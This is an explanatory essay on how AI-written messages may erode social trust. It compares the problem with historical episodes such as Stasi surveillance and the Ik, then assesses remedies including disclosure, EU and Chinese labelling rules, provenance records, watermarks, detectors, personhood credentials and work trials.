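Neighbouring places tend to be similar in climate, wealth, history and much else, so a study of 185 ethnic groups contains less independent evidence than 185 unrelated groups would provide. It also means that two unrelated things that both vary gradually across a map will often seem connected. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) demonstrated this by generating pairs of unrelated patterns across 250 imaginary towns. A standard test should have found a connection in about 5% of cases, but it found one in 38%.

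They then retested 30 well-known studies that link present conditions to the distant past. The finding on the slave trade and mistrust survived a simple adjustment for broad geographical trends but not a stricter one, after which a relationship at least as strong would arise by chance 58% of the time. Only two of the 30 studies passed the stricter test at the usual 5% level.

Using distance from the coast does not remove this problem, because that distance changes gradually across a map. The lack of a coastal pattern on other continents partly answers the objection, but that evidence comes from a limited set of countries. Conley and Kelly stress that failing their test does not prove there is no effect, and they retested only one of the main results from each study. Historians have good evidence that people betrayed their neighbours and relatives, but it is much less certain that anyone can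 still measure the consequences.

### Informers in East Germany

East Germany is a more recent case, with survey data from people who lived through it. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi also tried to ruin the reputations of people it suspected by spreading distorted stories about them.

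Even such a small share of informers could make people wary of everyone. If the informers were spread evenly, someone with 50 acquaintances had about a one-in-three chance of knowing at least one, with no way to tell who it was.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Berlin decided almost all government policy, but each Stasi district office ran its own surveillance, so these neighbours had the same laws and often similar economies but different numbers of informers. The study uses the average number of informers elsewhere in each district, so that a county's own peculiarities do not affect the result. It classifies people by where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they had since moved.

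In a simple comparison of all counties, people from more heavily watched counties were slightly more trusting. A comparison of neighbouring counties showed the opposite. After all the adjustments, an increase of one standard deviation in informers lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations, or about four percentage points on the usual survey question. People from heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and earned about €84 less a month.

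This result deserves some caution because its direction changes with the method. A plausible reason for the change is that the Stasi may have placed more informers where people were more active in public life. Differences between neighbouring counties in voting and employment before the war were also not associated with the number of informers. Comparing neighbours removes many of the broad geographical trends that complicate the African study, although there were only 14 districts to compare.

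Stasi surveillance may have reduced trust by more than 0.1 standard deviations. People in lightly watched counties also knew about the Stasi, and a comparison between counties misses any distrust shared by all of them. Comparisons between early and late adopters of AI also miss any distrust that both groups share.

### How long the distrust lasted

The survey asked about trust in strangers in 2003 and 2008, so the effect was still measurable more than a decade after East Germany ceased to exist. The effect probably began under the regime. Turnout was already lower in heavily watched counties in the 1990 elections, two years before citizens could ask to read their Stasi files. The shock of finding out who had informed on them therefore can't explain the lower turnout.

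There are signs of recovery. Lichter and colleagues found generally smaller effects across the outcomes they studied among respondents' children born in 1974 or later, who spent at most about 16 years under the regime. The effects on political interest and engagement also weakened during the 2000s. The researchers expect still smaller effects among people born after reunification, but too few of them had answered the questions to test this.

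### The Ik of Uganda

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik, a small people in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, in the mid-1960s. His book *The Mountain People* (1972) described a society without kindness. According to Scientific American's *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*, he reported that parents left young children to starve and that people snatched food from the elderly. Turnbull believed that selfishness had become part of Ik culture. He proposed rounding up the Ik and scattering them across Uganda in groups of about ten so that the culture would disappear.

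Turnbull's book became famous. The Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it, and Richard Dawkins used the Ik to illustrate how much human cultures differ. Few researchers went to check its account, because the area was remote and often dangerous. When the linguist Bernd Heine worked there in 1983, he found so little resemblance to it that he sometimes felt he was studying a different people.

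The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend did fieldwork among the Ik between 2016 and 2018 and saw households regularly share food, water, clothing and money. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe earth spirits punish those who don't. They consider sharing especially important in the dry season, when food runs short. One community had permanently taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raided Ik villages.

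Townsend also had 120 adults play the dictator game. Each player received 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage, and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the community. In the standard version, players gave away 23% on average, which is below the 35% average of 17 comparable studies in other societies but well within their normal range. Players gave significantly more when the researchers both described the recipient as needy and asked about the earth spirits. Each version had only 30 players, and Townsend recruited whoever was in the village that day. Still, one would expect an exceptionally selfish people to give less.

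Turnbull's visit coincided with a severe famine in 1965 and 1966, which killed several of the children and elders he knew. Starving people may fail to share because they have nothing to give and no strength to help. The Ik norm of sharing was strong 50 years later, but nobody measured Ik generosity before or during the famine, so we cannot tell whether the norm collapsed and returned or survived while people were unable to follow it.

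An observer could misread the effects of AI in the same way. An applicant who sends 40 chatbot-written letters during a bad year for jobs may still believe in honest applications, and write the next one alone when there is more time. Employers who ignore the letters may be short of time too. Researchers would need to see what people do when the pressure eases, and ask what they think others ought to do, to tell a lost norm from a reaction to pressure. The Ik case can't show whether a norm survives permanent pressure, because famines end and AI will keep text easy to produce.

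### A recovery in West Germany

Surveys in West Germany recorded trust rising in the decades after the Nazi state collapsed in 1945. The Nazi police had relied partly on ordinary people denouncing neighbours and colleagues. In 1959, in the five-country survey for Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba's *The Civic Culture*, about one in five West Germans said that most people could be trusted, compared with more than half of Americans. By the 1990s the West German figure had risen to about 40%, while the American figure had fallen well below its earlier level.

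No comparable survey exists from before the Nazis took power, so trust may have reached a new level rather than recovered. The surveys also can't show what caused the rise. West Germany gained working courts and a stable democracy, but it also became much richer, and people who had grown up after the war gradually replaced their elders. Any of these changes could have helped. The rise still shows that widespread distrust need not be permanent, even after neighbours have betrayed each other with the state's encouragement.

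It also took decades. Nunn and Wantchekon cite research on a different attitude, support for government intervention. The researchers found that the views of East and West Germans were slowly converging after reunification, and estimated that the gap left by 45 years of division would take 20 to 40 years to close.

### What seems to make distrust last

| Case | Who harmed whom | Duration | Role of institutions | Did children learn distrust? |
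|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Raiders, then also neighbours, friends and relatives | Over 400 years | Chiefs and courts often took part | Probably, if the effect is real |
| East Germany | Informers reported on people they knew | About 40 years | The state organised it, then dissolved | Partly, with weaker effects in those born later |
| The Ik | Hungry people withheld or took food | About two years of severe famine | None organised it | No sign of it 50 years later |
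| West Germany | People denounced neighbours and colleagues to the Nazi police | 12 years | The state encouraged it, then new institutions replaced it | Trust rose as later generations grew up |

Distrust seems to last longest when betrayal continues for generations and the authorities take part in it. Parents then have the time and a reason to teach their children caution, and the children have nobody reliable to appeal to. But duration, official involvement and the passing of distrust from parent to child mostly vary together in these four cases, so they can't show which matters most.

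The slave trade and the Stasi also differ in whether people could protect themselves by betraying others. During the slave trade, a family could trade captives for weapons to defend itself. The Stasi chose its own informers and generally turned volunteers away, so offering to inform was not reliable protection.

### What AI-mediated communication has in common with these cases

AI-mediated communication most resembles the East German case in that people can't see who is doing it. A friend's message may not be in the friend's own words, and people can come to doubt even friends who never use AI. People can also write with AI to protect themselves, as applicants do when they use a chatbot because their rivals do. AI-mediated communication may also last long enough for children to grow up with it, and they could learn from their parents' warnings to doubt messages, even if no one ever deceives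 them.

The stakes are very different, though. As in the bicycle example, the more harm misplaced trust does, the larger the share of honest people has to be for trust to be worthwhile. If misplaced trust does 99 times as much harm as well-placed trust does good, trusting people makes sense only when more than 99% of them are honest. For a family living near a slave port, misplaced trust could be that harmful. An insincere thank-you note does far less harm, so receiving one gives a person little reason to distrust people in general. Fraud with cloned voices is closer to the historical cases, since a person can lose their savings through one mistake.

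Most AI use isn't betrayal. An East German informer worked against the people who trusted him, but someone who asks a chatbot to reword an apology usually means the recipient no harm. In most democracies, courts and regulators also try to punish fraud, however slowly, and people can still meet face to face. If governments and companies routinely used AI to deceive the public, the situation would more closely resemble the slave trade and East Germany, because people would lose the institutions they rely on to stop others from deceiving them.

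### Why extreme cases are a poor guide to the odds

Researchers chose the slave trade and the Stasi because both were severe. Famous studies are rarely about societies that went through a new kind of deception and trusted about as much as before. Suppose 100 societies suffer a shock to honesty and five of them lose trust for generations. If scholars write mostly about those five, readers will conclude that lasting damage is normal, even though it happens only one time in 20.

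These cases may not set an upper limit on how much AI-written messages could damage trust. An AI-written email probably can't harm any one person more than the Stasi did, but even the Stasi recruited fewer than one person in 100 as an informer, while about one American adult in six already writes with AI at least weekly. A small loss of trust spread across billions of messages could still matter, and none of these cases is similar enough to show how large that loss would be.

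## Disclosure rules, proof of identity and evidence that is harder to fake

Most proposed remedies for AI-mediated communication give readers more information, such as a notice that AI was involved, proof of where a message came from, or evidence of what the sender can do without help. Nobody can impose order on apologies, cover letters or notes from new neighbours the way Congress could on paper money or a few large companies could on email.

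### What happens when people admit using AI

If people always disclosed when AI had written for them, readers could safely go back to assuming that a person wrote everything else and meant it. But senders have good reasons not to disclose it.

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who admitted using AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), trust in these experiments fell by 16% among students when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's adverts disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients when a graphic designer disclosed it.

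People who disclosed using AI were trusted less even when they said that it had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed the text. The loss of trust was only slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology. Schilke and Reimann argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate to them. In Glikson and Asscher's experiments on apologies, by contrast, using AI to correct grammar carried no clear penalty.

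Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, for instance after running the text through a detector.

Other research mostly agrees. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) lists similar penalties for news but mixed results for advertising, and notes that the experiments it reviews used only American, Dutch and British participants.

### When it pays to hide AI use

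Suppose that admitting AI use costs a sender 2 units of goodwill and that being exposed costs 5. Hiding costs nothing unless someone finds out, so if the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding costs 5*p* on average. That is less than 2 whenever *p* is below 40%. In general, hiding pays if:

chance of exposure < cost of admitting ÷ cost of exposure

| Cost of admitting | Cost of exposure | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
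|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10% |

A student whose university checks every essay might face a 40% chance of being caught using AI, but the chance is almost certainly lower for someone who sends a thank-you note. So although being caught does more damage than admitting it, a sender who thinks only of the consequences will usually hide their AI use. Under a voluntary rule, the people who disclose are mostly those who would feel bad about hiding it, and readers trust them less for disclosing.

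People who write without AI can't easily prove it by saying so, because a chatbot user can add the same sentence to a letter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) similarly argues that voluntary disclosure won't become a workable standard, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a middling price, so owners of good cars withdraw from the market.

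Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an honour system, since nobody can check it. Several planned to keep their statements vague because they worried about how readers would react. Shame can also discourage disclosure. One respondent quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools".

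Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations could make disclosure compulsory and use AI detectors to enforce it. Undisclosed AI use would then be more likely to be exposed, but everyone would depend on the detectors being right.

### Whether the penalty will fade

The alternative is to reduce the penalty for admitting AI use. If it fell from 2 to 0.5, disclosure would be the better choice once the chance of exposure passed 10%. Schilke and Reimann think a workplace that treats AI use as normal might soften the penalty, though they say it is unclear whether it will fade over time. The early Airbnb experiments are somewhat encouraging, because readers who thought AI had written every profile trusted the hosts no less.

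AI readers may already be more lenient about disclosed AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment with 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The researchers changed only each paper's statement about AI use, then had AI reviewers rate the paper. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. There was some evidence that ratings were lower when the statement credited an AI agent with the research or named an AI as an author.

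The penalty will probably fade faster for sales reports than for apologies. Using AI doesn't make a report's figures any worse, but an apology written with AI shows less effort, even to readers who are used to chatbots.

### Labelling laws in the EU and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes an amendment that gave companies more time to meet some of the article's requirements. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the article began to apply. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* and, for the last row, from Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

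| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Chatbots and AI agents tell people that they are AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Organisations label deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| New AI systems put a machine-readable mark in what they generate | 2 August 2026 |
| AI systems already on the market do the same | 2 December 2026 |
| Companies make their watermark detectors work together | 2 February 2027 |

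Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

These rules leave out nearly all the messages that strangers use to judge each other. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat text as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence therefore needs no label, even when it is about work. Individuals also don't have to label what they make with AI for purely personal purposes, and the Guidelines give students' homework as an example. The rule about chatbots doesn't apply when a person passes on the AI's words, as a customer service worker might. So nobody has to label an AI-written apology, dating message or cover letter.

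Even published text is exempt if a competent person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption makes sense if readers need, above all, someone to hold responsible.

The Guidelines are stricter about AI agents that deal with people directly. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. This helps people assign blame more than it helps them tell who wrote a message. A buyer who learns that an agent lied about a used car would at least know whose agent it was.

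China has had labelling rules since 1 September 2025. AI companies must add visible labels to many kinds of generated content and a hidden record to the file, and people who post such content must declare it. Platforms check for the hidden record and label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. A user can ask an AI company for content without a visible label, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months. The duty to declare goes further than the EU's rules, which put no such duty on individuals posting for personal reasons. But it applies to publishing through online platforms, so it doesn't seem to cover a message from one person to another.

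### Labels and persuasion

One argument for labels is that they put readers on their guard. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as paying college athletes, before and after reading a short argument about it written by GPT-4o. Some were told the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human expert, and the rest saw no label.

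The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. Even at the edge of that margin, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Almost 95% of participants who saw the label believed it, so they hadn't just ignored it. The label also didn't change how accurate they thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

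Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, notes that the arguments were deliberately factual and logical, which may have made them hard to dismiss. Gallegos and colleagues also chose topics on which few people had firm opinions. Results for news are different. Sahebi and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true and written by a person, because readers assumed no human had been involved.

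An AI label does a lot of harm to an apology and none to an argument about college sport, probably because readers can judge an argument by its contents, whoever wrote it, but can judge an apology only by what it shows about the sender. If so, labels do little to protect readers from propaganda but strongly affect how they receive personal messages, which the law exempts from labelling.

### Provenance records

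A provenance record is data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was made. Under the most widely used standard, known as C2PA, it works like this:

1. A camera or an editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file. Any change to the file would change the fingerprint.
2. It writes a record that contains the fingerprint and details such as the date, the device and any edits.
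3. It signs the record with a secret key.
4. The recipient's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If they don't match, someone has altered the file or the record.

A landlord's photo of a flat could carry a record proving that it came from a camera last week. The photo could still mislead, because the landlord may have hung a picture over the damp. Caller authentication can't show that a caller is honest either. A missing record doesn't prove that a photo is fake, since a screenshot loses the record and many websites remove it.

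The method barely helps with letters and chat messages because, as Paul, Weiss notes, plain text can't carry such a record. The details that make a record convincing can also be dangerous. A record showing when, where and on whose phone a witness photographed police violence could identify that witness. The witness can remove those details, but doing so weakens the record.

### Watermarks in text

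A text watermark survives copying because it is in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple version in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking program uses the previous one to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows how the program divides the vocabulary can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

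Someone writing without AI would use about 100 green tokens in every 200. The odds of using 130 by chance are less than one in 50,000. In a text of 40 tokens, the same proportion is 26, which happens by chance about one time in 25, so relying on that evidence would lead to far too many false accusations.

Short messages are hard to mark, and the EU's voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, exempts text under 200 tokens, or around 150 words. Most thank-you notes are shorter than that. Someone who sends a long letter copied from a chatbot has no duty to disclose anything, but the company that made the chatbot has to mark the text. Under the code, the company must also offer a detector that is in principle free, so a suspicious recipient could check the letter. If many recipients did, senders would be more likely to be exposed, and more of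 them might find it better to be open.

Watermarks don't seem to make text noticeably worse. Google tested its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated marked and unmarked ones about equally. But watermarks are easy to remove. A sender can ask a second, unmarked model to reword the text, and anyone who runs a downloadable model can turn the watermark off. People determined to deceive will do this, so watermarks mostly identify AI text from people who saw no reason to hide it.

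The basic watermark reveals only that a particular company's AI wrote the text. A company could also use it to encode which account requested the text. This would help trace fraudsters, but it would also unmask whistleblowers. A recipient who checks a letter with a company's detector also has to show the letter to that company.

### Detectors and false accusations

An AI-text detector does not need a watermark. Developers train it on human and AI writing, and it estimates which of the two a new text more closely resembles. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it six months later.

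In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English exam for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written but made almost no mistakes with essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

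Detectors have improved a great deal since then. In a 2025 comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the best commercial detector made almost no false accusations on longer passages. Even a good detector can mislead, though, if AI use is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- If 200 of 1,000 letters are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 16 honest ones, so 8% of its accusations are false.
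- If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of its accusations are false.

A person who writes 50 letters a year without AI would be falsely accused of using it about once a year on average. They would suffer the heavier penalty for exposure and have no way to prove their innocence.

Human judgment can't replace AI detectors. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) found little evidence that readers could tell AI-written health advice from human advice. Neither training nor having the condition being discussed made a difference. The clues readers relied on in the text didn't work.

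### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential could stop people from escaping a bad reputation under a new name. It shows that a different person is behind each account, without showing who. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described how it could work in 2024:

1. A person proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that they are a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
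2. The person's phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds a matching public key to its list.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that its key matches one on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym calculated from the secret key. It is always the same on that website but different on every other one.

If the website bans the pseudonym, the person can't come back with a new account. Websites also can't combine their records to track the person across the internet.

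The credential doesn't show that a person wrote anything, because someone can log in with it and let a chatbot write every message. People can also sell or rent out their credentials, but requiring one still makes deception more expensive. If a credential rents for £20, a fraudster needs £2,000 to run 100 accounts, which now cost almost nothing. If there are several issuers, each person might get several credentials, but a single issuer could shut people out of much of the internet.

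Privacy is most at risk in the first step, when people sign up. The best-known private scheme, World, photographs people's irises to make sure nobody signs up twice. Kenya suspended World's sign-ups in 2023, and Spain ordered it to stop collecting iris data in 2024. Relying on passports avoids eye scans but leaves out people without papers. Websites would also have to avoid asking for the credential everywhere, because the people who most need anonymity, such as those escaping a violent partner, have the most reason to distrust a promise that nobody can trace them.

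### AI drafts that distort less

Developers could also change what AI writes. In a follow-up study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI from making writers' opinions seem more extreme, so that readers would understand the writers' views more accurately.

Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the distortion. The researchers then trained two models on ratings from their main study. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI draft. The other used only the writer's notes to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The AI produced several drafts, and the program picked the one with the smallest gap between the two predictions. This cut the distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4 on a 100-point scale.

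Writers preferred the less extreme AI drafts to their own versions in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers' impressions of a writer tend to be correlated, so these drafts also lost over a quarter of the boost to how clear and confident the writer seemed. Writers wanted to sound confident without sounding extreme, but the method could not fully separate the two.

Senders would also give up an advantage by using less distorting tools. In another experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive than human ones only where AI had greatly changed readers' impression of the writer. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to build less distorting tools unless someone finds a way to avoid this trade-off. Still, writers chose the more accurate drafts over their own words nearly half the time, so many people might use such drafts if a company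 offered them as an option. Similar methods might correct how AI judges people, where instructions have had mixed results too.

### Evidence that AI can't easily produce

Readers can also stop relying on the text and look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as the supervised work trials in Vaccari's model of job applications.

The earlier signalling example shows why trials help. Being thought able was worth 10 units, so an able applicant had to spend 5 on a letter that would cost a less able one 10. Now suppose an hour of supervised work costs an able applicant 1 and a less able one 5. With a one-hour trial, an able applicant needs to spend only 2.5 on the letter, for a total of 3.5. With a two-hour trial, an able applicant needs only the basic letter and spends 2 in total.

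But more testing doesn't always help. Vaccari shows that if employers must offer somewhat longer trials, an AI company may find it more profitable to sell to less able applicants than to able ones. Both groups then submit the same application, and employers learn less. This happens only while trials are too short to deter imitation on their own.

Some live tests work much better than others. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues combined decades of studies on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had a correlation of 0.42 with performance, work samples 0.33 and unstructured interviews only 0.19. An employer who replaces cover letters with an informal chat may therefore gain little. In remote interviews, candidates can also read out a chatbot's answers, and by 2025 companies including Google had brought back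 some interviews in person.

The main obstacle to testing applicants is time. The average job on Freelancer.com attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, so giving every applicant an hour's trial would take 63 hours. Employers can test only a shortlist, which they have to choose in some other way, most obviously by track record. Clients have already turned to work histories. A website could also show clients how long each applicant spent on a proposal, since that time still predicted good work after ChatGPT. But it would probably stop doing so once applicants knew it was being shown, because anyone can leave a page open without working on it.

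Outside work, the simplest evidence of sincerity that is hard to fake is a visit in person. A neighbour who comes round to apologise about the fence gives up an evening and has to face your reaction, which a chatbot can't do for them. Families can protect themselves from cloned voices by agreeing on a secret word, as the FBI advised in 2024. Neither remedy needs new technology or gives a company data, but both work best between people who already know each other.

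### Who loses when trust returns to personal networks

Employers can also use referrals to shorten a list of applicants. In experiments on an online job market, Amanda Pallais and Emily Sands found that workers referred by other workers performed better and stayed longer than those without a referral, even when their CVs looked no better. Someone who vouches for a friend risks their own reputation, which a chatbot can't do.

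But people mostly know people like themselves. Suppose a firm has 80 employees from one group and 20 from another. Each employee refers one person, and nine in ten employees in each group refer someone from their own group. Only 26 of the 100 people referred will come from the smaller group, even if half of all suitable applicants do. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the other group. In an experiment in Malawi, Lori Beaman and colleagues found that men referred few women for a job, although they could find qualified women when the researchers specifically asked for them.

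Immigrants, people from small towns and those who were the first in their family to go to university lose the most, because they have fewer contacts to vouch for them. Relying on track records also shuts out newcomers. Meeting in person is harder for disabled people, carers and anyone who can't afford to travel. AI could have helped some of these people, such as skilled workers with weak written English.

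Social trust also suffers, by definition, if people deal only with people they know or friends of friends. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that close networks make people feel safe without teaching them to trust outsiders, and that people who stay in them miss better opportunities elsewhere. An employer who hires only through referrals may avoid serious mistakes but won't find out how many strangers would have done the job well.

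Employers could limit this by keeping a few places for applicants without a track record. A client with 63 applications who can supervise ten trials might choose seven applicants by their record and draw three by lot from those without one. The lottery would take three hours and give newcomers a chance to earn their first review. Nobody seems to have tested this as a response to AI-written applications, but a site that already records who gets hired and how the work turns out could easily try it.
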